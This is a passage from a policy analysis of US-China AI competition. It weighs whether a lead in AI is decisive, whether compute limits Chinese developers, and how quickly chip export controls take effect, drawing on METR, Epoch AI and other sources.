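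If the leader's progress doubles in speed, a six-month lead is worth 12 months of progress at the ordinary pace. METR's plausible range for the acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times, gives about 8 to 18 months. That is a substantial gain for the leader, but far less than the 30 months in the example. These figures also assume that the follower has not accelerated yet. METR studied one American company, so its estimate does not show how much faster Chinese developers have become.

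Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included, and that the public models alone could also fit one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Comparing released models may therefore understate the American lead. A Chinese company also cannot copy the outputs of a model it cannot access.

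Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company told investors on November 10 that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading. But Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

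In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. Zinner writes that, by METR's calculation, the private version of Anthropic's August report implied a factor of 1.97.

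### Whether the acceleration will continue

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed, because progress comes from using more training compute as well as from finding better algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, supposes that each normally contributes half. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

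Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labor and experimental compute matter equally, so research output rises with the square root of labor. Researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's employees informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

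In the same model, the fivefold example would require algorithms to improve nine times as fast if compute still supplied half of ordinary progress and grew no faster. Researchers would then have to work 81 times as fast, and faster still if ideas became harder to find. This might happen if AI systems replaced most human researchers, but it is well beyond what METR measured.

Cotra nevertheless thinks that the acceleration could build on itself very quickly. Faster researchers produce better AI, which speeds them up further, and a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

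A bottleneck can appear suddenly when AI speeds up only part of a job. One commenter discussing a note by the METR researcher Kwa considered people who spend half their time coding and half on other work that coding cannot replace. Even if AI made the coding instant, their output could at most double, and further improvement would depend on automating the other half. METR's finding of a twofold acceleration is therefore compatible with either much faster progress next year or a plateau.

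### What would make an advantage permanent

Even a gap of 30 months eventually disappears if the follower keeps advancing and the leader slows down. To gain a permanent advantage, the leader must either keep widening the gap or use its temporary lead to do something the follower cannot undo. People who accept premise 2 usually have one of four mechanisms in mind.

The most direct way a lead of months could become decisive is through AI that improves AI. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute becomes an advantage in algorithms, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements. As models take over more of this research, that company pulls further ahead. This is the case in which the leader progresses at five times the ordinary speed and the follower at only three. The gap will last only if the follower stays short of compute and cannot copy the leader's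 discoveries, and if no physical limit slows the leader down.

Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that "middle AI powers" such as India, Japan and the European Union might never catch up if building models keeps requiring colossal amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and AI can rapidly improve itself. He counts China as one of the two dominant powers, alongside the United States, so his argument does not show that China would be left behind for good.

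A cyber advantage would let the leader break into a rival's networks, steal its secrets or damage its AI projects. To make the lead permanent this way, the leader would have to keep damaging those projects for years while the rival repaired its software, rebuilt its data centers and disconnected its most important machines. It would also have to avoid provoking retaliation it could not tolerate. The rival's defenses would improve as its models did.

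The leader gains a military advantage only if it turns better models into weapons and gets them to its forces before the rival can counter them. Anthropic expects a new ability to coordinate drone swarms or choose targets to reach the field "in weeks, not years". That is plausible where an army can install new software on drones it already owns, but much less plausible for a new submarine.

Faster economic growth would let a country outspend its rivals on everything, including chips, but a short head start would not make a huge difference unless growth were extraordinary. If AGI raised American growth from 2% a year to 20%, and China got the same boost six months later, the head start would raise the size of the American economy relative to China's by only about 8%. If AGI instead made each economy double every year, the gain would be about 40%. For growth to give the United States lasting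 dominance, China would have to remain unable to use comparable AI for years, or the United States would have to use its extra wealth to hold China back.

### Several contests instead of one race

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Colin Kahl, who was under secretary of defense for policy under President Biden, rejects the idea that one country will win. He argues that the United States and China are competing to build the best models, to control chips and data centers, to spread their technology and standards abroad, and to put AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A country can lead in one of these areas without leading in the others. Kahl thinks the most likely result is "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which American companies keep the best models and Chinese companies do better at spreading cheaper ones and applying AI to physical machines.

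This is an argument against premise 2, not for selling chips. Kahl warns that H200 sales could help Chinese companies gain ground abroad and in manufacturing while the United States leads only in the most advanced services. If he is right, chips matter in several contests, and a country could have good reason to withhold them even though none of those contests ends in total victory.

The argument is weaker if AGI can do the work that now separates these contests. A system that can do nearly all cognitive work could design factory robots, plan supply chains and write the software that runs them, so a large lead in models might become a lead in manufacturing. Anthropic similarly predicts that frontier AI will shorten research in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials. Kahl's judgment that the difference between the best American and Chinese models was marginal for many practical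 uses also dates from January 2026, before METR's evidence of acceleration. Still, the United States would need factories to build the robots that an American AI designed, while China could build them only if it obtained the designs.

A broader objection is that national power comes from using a technology throughout an economy, not from inventing it first. Jeffrey Ding, whose work on general-purpose technologies supports this view, criticized Anthropic's 2028 paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He mocked its short window by calling AGI "always two years away from being two years away". He also challenged the assumption that countries will put new AI capabilities to use almost immediately.

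Only the second criticism bears on premise 2. Past forecasts may have been too early, but that does not refute METR's measurements, which are evidence about what is happening now. Slow adoption is a more serious problem. If a hospital needs three years to change its records, staff and legal procedures before it can use an AI doctor, an American lead of six months in AI doctors may vanish before it affects many patients.

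*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, gives further reasons to expect delays. In it, the political scientist James Fearon imagines an AGI with brilliant ideas for drone swarms. Someone would still have to build factories, organize production and make thousands of small decisions about how an army will use the drones. The people involved would want different things and know things that the AGI does not. Fearon thinks greater intelligence can reduce these difficulties but not remove them.

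AGI might spread faster than electricity did, because it could do some of the reorganizing that adoption requires. An office that would need years to train its staff on new software might instead use AI workers that already know it. This would speed adoption most in work done entirely on computers, such as hacking, programming and AI research. A lead of months is therefore most likely to matter in those fields, and least likely to matter where the leader needs factories, legal changes or the cooperation of millions of people.

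### What a nuclear-armed rival can prevent

The most ambitious version of premise 2 is that the leader could subdue its rivals by force. Amodei suggests something like this when he compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines. But China, unlike the swordsmen, would have nuclear weapons.

Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that, to overcome nuclear deterrence, AGI would have to either destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before they were used or provide a nearly perfect defense against them. A successful first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as intended. Nobody could test the whole operation beforehand, so even a very intelligent system could not reliably estimate the chance of success.

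A defense would face similar problems. An opponent could keep its command systems off outside networks and choose among attack plans by flipping coins in private, and an AI without access to the results could not predict the choice. If missile defense became excellent, the opponent could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon accepts that some imaginable abilities, such as controlling the minds of a country's leaders, would defeat these precautions. But someone who assumes that AGI can do anything the laws of physics permit can say little about policy. In that case, Fearon thinks racing for AGI would make little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough to trust even one's own government with such power.

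He uses North Korea to show how little wealth and conventional strength matter against a country with nuclear weapons. Its population is less than half of South Korea's and its economy is tiny compared with its rivals' economies, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even enormous economic growth from AGI would therefore not let either the United States or China conquer the other, which weakens the fear that the United States would be conquered if it lost the race.

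Fearon's argument that conquest is unlikely applies to current AI, AGI and superintelligence, and does not depend critically on whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2048. But he thinks shorter timelines could be more dangerous, because governments might panic.

Nuclear weapons deter invasion, but they do not stop a leading country from dominating the chip industry, stealing secrets or winning over other countries. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that cares more about Taiwan might prevail over one with better weapons, but better weapons could still affect how much each side is willing to risk. His argument gives strong reason to doubt that a lead would end all rivalry, but much less reason to doubt that it would bring large, lasting benefits short of conquest.

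Other contributors to the collection are more worried about the race itself. Miles Brundage expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027 and warns that companies and governments will cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Sarah Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty before AGI would be more dangerous than a fast and transparent race. Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack to prevent it, so belief in premise 2 could cause a war even if the premise were false.

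### What remains without a finish line

Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it can suggest a finish line, and Anthropic expects a contest that nobody wins for good. It describes four fronts and ranks the quality of models first. The others are the adoption of models at home, their distribution abroad, and each country's ability to stay politically stable through the economic changes.

Yet the same paper describes how a large American lead would reinforce itself. Better American models would attract foreign customers, allies and scientists, which would make it easier for the United States to stay ahead but would not guarantee it.

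Premise 2 now rests mostly on the value of time. With a lead of a year or two, the United States would have the most powerful models in 2028, and China would have equivalents in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects American officials to use that time to set rules for AI, protect computer networks and negotiate with Beijing from a stronger position. It also argues that companies in a close race would feel more pressure to release models without enough safety testing. A longer lead over China would relieve only part of that pressure, because American companies also race one another.

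The weaker premise changes what supporters of denial have to prove. If the first country to AGI won everything, even a slightly better chance of being first could outweigh any plausible revenue from chip sales. But extending a lead that was already secure would be worth nothing, since winning by nine months would be no better than winning by six. If a lead is valuable for the time it provides, the extra three months matter, and they matter more when progress is fast. But their value is limited, so supporters have to weigh it against what the United States would give up to get them.

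## Judging whether compute is what limits Chinese AI

Premise 3 is that compute is what limits Chinese AI, so Chinese developers would build better AI sooner if they had more chips. The evidence seems mixed. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs and progress. Yet in early December 2026 the best openly released Chinese model was only about three months behind American models.

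### Experiments and AI researchers

Developers use more of their compute on experiments than a model's published cost suggests. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training run, which produces the finished model, takes less than half of research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that final runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If the same ratio held for DeepSeek, the work leading up to V3's final run of 2.8 million chip-hours took another 25 million.

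Serving users takes up chips that could be used for research, but it also helps pay for research and may improve the models directly. Nathan Lambert suggests in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that companies with closed models could train them continuously on user feedback.

As AI agents do more of the research that salaried humans do now, developers need chips to run the agents as well as the experiments. An agent that writes code and plans experiments occupies chips for as long as it works. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If two developers have equally good models and one has ten times as many chips to spare for this work, it can run ten times as many agents.

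Experiments and AI researchers are therefore likely to matter more than the final training run. People who expect AGI soon because AI is automating AI research have a stronger reason to accept premise 3 than those who expect it soon for other reasons.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A shortage of chips does China less harm if its many talented AI researchers can make up for missing experiments. A careful researcher might work out in advance that nine of ten ideas will fail and test only the tenth. But many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and developers find this out only by running the large model.

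Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute and developers respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, developers can replace compute with researchers fairly easily. When it is below 1, each is of limited use without the other, and at zero neither can replace the other at all.

The standard formula for research effort is (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where K is compute, L is research labor and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. The halves give compute and labor equal weight. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of an American rival's research compute and wants to match its research effort by hiring. The number of researchers it needs depends heavily on σ:

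| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Researchers needed, relative to the American rival |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 10 times as many |
| 0.89 | 24 times as many |
| 0.5 | No number is enough |

Cotra's model of AI research, in which output rises with the square root of labor, is the case where σ is 1.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the paper measures how far the developers shifted from people to chips in response. Its estimate of 2.58 would mean that researchers and compute can easily replace each other.

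They then adjusted for the growth of AI models. A useful experiment in 2024 had to be far larger than one in 2016, because it had to show what would happen in a far larger model. So they measured how many near-frontier experiments a developer could run, rather than its raw compute. The estimated elasticity was then −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

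The second result stayed close to zero or below it when Whitfill and Wu varied their assumptions, but the first changed more. It fell to 1.49, with a margin of error that includes 1, when they used only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but an estimate of 0.89 implies that compute and researchers are complements rather than substitutes. In the table above, it raises the number of researchers needed from 2.5 times the rival's to 24 times.

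Neither result deserves much confidence, because the data on research compute are poor. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every developer's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that implies research compute was nine times training compute. Using the wrong ratio matters little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, both results could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because it in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments stayed constant.

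Research in 2026 has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and propose that AI companies give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more compute and compare the results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labor, but leaves that possibility out of its model.

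There is separate evidence that a developer short of compute gets less out of the same ideas. Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that better algorithms for the main stage of training raised efficiency about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. At those rates, the gain after three years would be nearly 16-fold for the largest models and about 3.4-fold for small ones. A Chinese developer that reads about every American discovery may still be unable to train a model large enough to benefit fully.

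If σ really is about 2.58, China could plausibly make up for much of a tenfold compute gap today by hiring more human researchers. But once AI systems do most of the research, a country short of chips is also short of researchers, so a high σ no longer helps it much.

### How much compute China has

The most widely cited figures compare Huawei's chip output with Nvidia's. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, measured by total processing performance. The figures appear to come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues that Huawei has almost no chance of closing the gap.

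Epoch AI reached nearly the same number for 2026 by estimating how much memory Huawei could obtain and how many chips it could build with it. Its median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so analysts compare output in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's total is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary published in September, describes the same gap as roughly 25 times.

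These figures cover only two companies' production. The American total also includes AI chips made by Google and Amazon, and China's includes the many foreign chips its companies use. Anthropic cites a study, which it does not name in its text, estimating that if Washington tightened its controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, leaving China with about 8% of the combined total. Because the estimate depends on tighter controls, it does not describe the balance in May 2026, when Anthropic published it.

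Rented chips provide a large part of China's compute. ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, put China's rented foreign compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is more than all the compute Huawei will produce that year. The 2027 forecast predates the November rule on remote access, so it is better read as an estimate of what China would have rented without the rule.

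Direct sales could matter as much. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so the 890,000 H200s that the January 2026 terms would have allowed would equal Huawei's entire output for the year. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

The gap also appears in individual data centers. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. The site has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. China has abundant electricity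 and the site has room to grow, so a lack of power or land does not explain its small size. The capacity of one site is not a measure of China's total compute, but it limits how large a training run Huawei could do in one place.

### Lithography and memory

Huawei faces limits on both how much each chip can do and how many it can make. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it prints with older ones, passing each wafer through several times to draw finer lines. Every extra pass slows production and adds chances for error. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to Epoch, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch does not expect China to make machines comparable to the extreme-ultraviolet ones until after 2030.

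High-bandwidth memory is the more urgent problem. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch expects them to use it up in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make this year, only about 240,000 will contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use slower, more ordinary memory, and the remaining 510,000 will depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

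Chinese memory production is growing quickly, but Nvidia's chips are improving quickly too. Epoch compares Nvidia with what Huawei could make from domestic high-bandwidth memory:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute produced | Nearly 200 times | About 100 times |

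Epoch estimates that Huawei's output in 2028 would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply it that year. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. A new chip design that needs less memory would change these forecasts. But Huawei would still be far behind even if Epoch were wrong by a factor of three.

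### How far behind Chinese models are

On December 3, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. The best American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. An earlier Claude model had reached that level 93 days before.

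The size of the lag depends on the measurement date. Kimi was 52 days behind on October 23, when customers could first use it online (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and 64 days behind on November 4, when Moonshot published the weights. The lag then grew by a day each day because no stronger Chinese open-weight model followed.

A gap in scores can also widen quickly. On Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, Kimi scored 55 at launch, three points behind the leader. By December 4, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). American companies had released several new models since Kimi's launch.

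Longer-run averages are somewhat larger. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably more accurate.

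These figures only approximate the American lead over China, because some open-weight models are American and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. The figures also cover only models that the public can use, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that unreleased American models are further ahead. A reasonable estimate of the lead is three to six months for public models and more for unreleased ones.

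### How a tenfold gap becomes a few months

A lead of months is less surprising given how fast AI is progressing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. Together these raise effective compute about 13.5-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute and equally good algorithms would be about ten and a half months behind.

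Suppose the follower also needs only a quarter as much compute because it learns from the leader's models. Its effective disadvantage falls from 10 times to 2.5 times, a lag of about four months, which is close to what Epoch measured. That saving is assumed, so the match does not prove that this is what happened, but it shows that a small lead is possible despite a huge compute gap.

By the same rough arithmetic, halving China's compute through further denial would increase its lag once, by about three months. If American compute then grew one and a half times as fast as China's, the lag would grow by roughly two more months each year. These estimates assume that the other ways of catching up keep working as well as before.

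**Efficiency gains** are the most durable of these ways, because a developer keeps what it has learned when its chip supply shrinks. Scarcity also gives Chinese researchers a reason to look for such gains, and DeepSeek found several important ones. But *Keeping up with the GPTs* questions whether developers with little compute discover more than those with a lot. OpenAI and Google, which have a lot of compute, produced modern language models and reasoning models. If China's compute fell further, its developers could test fewer new ideas and would probably make discoveries more slowly.

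**Open publication** lets followers skip research that others have already done. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Cutting China's compute would leave this knowledge available but make it harder to use, since MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. American companies can also read Chinese papers and download Chinese models, so publication narrows the gap less than it seems to.

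**Distillation** favors the follower more clearly. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) this way. About 4 billion were enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 model into smaller ones. In its essay, Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

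Distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distillation also cannot fully replace reinforcement learning, a compute-intensive method in which a model improves through its own trial and error.

Cutting the chip supply further would not stop distillation, because it needs so few chips. American developers could do more to stop it by blocking suspicious accounts or keeping their best models private. The effect of such defenses may already have been tested. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (She Zongming, 2026), a Chinese commentary, describes more than two months without a major Chinese release after Anthropic and others strengthened their defenses. Some observers concluded from this gap that Chinese progress had depended on distillation.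 She Zongming took the later release of Kimi K3.1 Pro as proof that Chinese developers could advance without copying, and noted that Moonshot credits the earlier Kimi K3 to its own changes in model design. A single model cannot settle the question, partly because Moonshot could have used data it collected before the defenses went up.

**Rented chips** are a simpler explanation for part of the small lead, because they make the compute gap smaller than Chinese production suggests. They are the one source that chip policy can remove directly, and the November 2026 rule is meant to do so.

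Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote in late November that Washington and American developers had moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time. That makes 2027 a much better test of premise 3 than any earlier year. If the restrictions hold and Chinese models are still only three months behind at the end of 2027, compute matters less for staying close behind the leading models than this arithmetic suggests.

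### What Chinese developers say

Chinese executives mostly describe compute as a serious constraint. In January 2026, eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported that industry leaders were lowering expectations of catching up. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be "actually widening". The next month, Yicai reported that Zhipu had asked for help with a shortage of computing resources. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge".

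Executives who want to buy more chips have a reason to stress how badly they need them, and Anthropic has a reason to quote them because it wants stricter controls. Still, the executives' statements are consistent with what their companies do. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

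Chinese chips are already useful for running finished models for users. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. But when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Epoch reports, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia.

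Training on Chinese chips is possible, however. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses the delivery company Meituan's announcement that it had trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic processors. China's problem is therefore mainly that it has too few of these chips and that each training run on them takes longer and costs more.

### The earlier case that hardware controls had failed

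Gupta, Walker and Reddie argued in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) that hardware controls were futile. Their main example was the Chinese company Tencent, which used better software to get strong results for its Hunyuan-Large model from Nvidia's weak H20 chips. Caputo argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that developers were turning from ever-larger training runs to models that reason for longer before they answer. This shift would make rules based on the size of a training run much less effective.

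Both papers were partly right. Chinese developers have stayed close behind with fewer and weaker chips, and reasoning models have become standard. But reasoning has not made chips less important. A model that reasons for an hour occupies chips for an hour, and training it to reason takes many rounds of trial and error. Coding agents have added to this demand. Chip controls, unlike rules about training runs, affect every use of a chip, including the uses that have grown fastest since 2025.

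The stronger objection today is that the expected effect has been slow to appear. Lambert, quoted in 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, was surprised that closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers had. He also thinks that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, so part of the expected gap may exist without showing up in test scores.

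### When compute is binding

Compute already limits a Chinese developer that wants to reach the frontier first. The developer cannot take the lead by distilling other companies' models or reading about their discoveries. It has to run its own experiments, many of them large, while its rivals have about ten times the compute. A new algorithm could still put it ahead for a time, but the rivals could copy the algorithm and run it on more chips. Compute will limit the developer more as AI does more of the research.

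Compute only partly limits how closely Chinese developers can follow the frontier. A follower needs enough chips for its own experiments and a large final run, and Moonshot evidently had enough in 2026. Each halving of a follower's chips would lengthen its lag by something like three months, and more chips would shorten it. If American companies stopped releasing their best models, compute would limit Chinese developers much more, because they would have to rediscover what they now copy.

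Compute limits deployment most directly. With the same model, a company with half as many chips can answer about half as many questions or run half as many AI workers. Models that need less compute help, and Huawei's chips are better suited to running models than to training them. Memory bandwidth often determines how fast a finished model can answer, and Epoch estimates that in 2028 Huawei will produce about 3% as much of it as Nvidia, compared with 1% as much processing power. That would still leave China far short of chips if AI workers became a large part of the economy. But a few hundred chips might be plenty for a team of hackers or a military planning staff.

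## Estimating how soon chip controls take effect

Premise 4 is that denial reduces China's compute before AGI arrives. A new export ban blocks some of the chips a Chinese company would have received later, but the company keeps the chips it already has. Once deliveries fall, it takes more months for the shortfall to make the company's models worse than they would have been. If AGI is only a year or two away, a ban issued today might have very little effect before it arrives.

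The Effective Altruism Forum post that called it "too late" for chip production policy under short timelines based that claim on this delay. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote an early estimate of chip smuggling, replied that the delay depends on what the government restricts. He estimated that a company needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model on them, so a ban on finished chips would start to weaken models after 12 to 30 months. He expected a ban on chipmaking machines to take about five years to have that effect. A rule made in 2025 would affect Chinese models from about 2027 if it covered chips and from about 2030 if it covered machines.

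The post's author conceded the point about chip controls because of these estimates, but still thought a control that only begins to work in 2030 is irrelevant to anyone who expects AGI by then.

### From a new rule to a weaker model

Grunewald's range for finished chips seems reasonable. King (2026) allows at least three to six months for testing and commissioning chips in a new data center in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* A shortage affects users sooner than models, because a company can run an existing model on new chips as soon as they work.

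Controls on rented chips can act faster because the tenant has nothing to install and loses the compute on the day the rental ends. If the Bureau of Industry and Security refuses licenses to existing data centers under the November 2026 rule, some Chinese developers could lose compute as soon as the deadline passes on February 17, 2027. If developing a model then takes 6 to 18 months, as Grunewald estimates, the first weaker models would appear between August 2027 and August 2028.

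Controls on memory take longer to have an effect because buyers can stockpile it. China's stockpile from before the December 2024 controls is only now running out, so those controls took about two years to cause a real shortage.

Controls on chipmaking machines take effect most slowly, since a factory that cannot buy new machines keeps using its old ones. Chinese chipmakers lost access to extreme-ultraviolet lithography in 2019, and Grunewald thinks the damage was apparent by 2023.

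| New control on | Time until China has less compute | Time until its models are weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it already rents | 3 months | 9 to 21 months |
| Finished chips | 6 to 12 months | 12 to 30 months |
| Memory | About 2 years, given a large stockpile | 3 to 4 years |
| Chipmaking machines | 2 to 4 years | About 5 years |

### How a shortage builds up

Once a control begins to work, the shortage grows gradually, because China keeps the compute it already has. The following example uses invented numbers.

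Suppose China holds 100 units of compute and adds 80 a year. Of those 80, it makes 20 at home, imports 30 legally, smuggles in 10 and gets 20 from new rentals. The United States then ends legal imports and new rentals, so China adds only 30 a year. After three months China has 107.5 units instead of 120, a shortfall of 10%. After two years it has 160 instead of 260, a shortfall of 38%.

ChinaTalk estimated in May 2026 that China's AI sector needed about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If the stock of 100 units represents that amount, the 30 units of legal imports represent about 840,000 chips as fast as an H100. This is close to the 890,000 H200s that the January 2026 terms would have allowed, though far more than China has bought under them.

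In one respect, the example understates how quickly denial would take effect, because it keeps China's annual supply constant. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, about 60% of the compute in use at the end of a year is less than a year old. A country that stopped receiving new chips would quickly fall behind the rest of the world, even if it kept all its old ones.

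### Turning the shortfall into months

A 38% shortfall can mean a delay of more than three years or of about four months, depending on what else is improving.

The first case counts only physical compute. Without the ban, China would have reached 260 units after two years. Under the ban it adds 30 a year, so it needs 160 ÷ 30 = 5.3 years to get there, a delay of 3.3 years.

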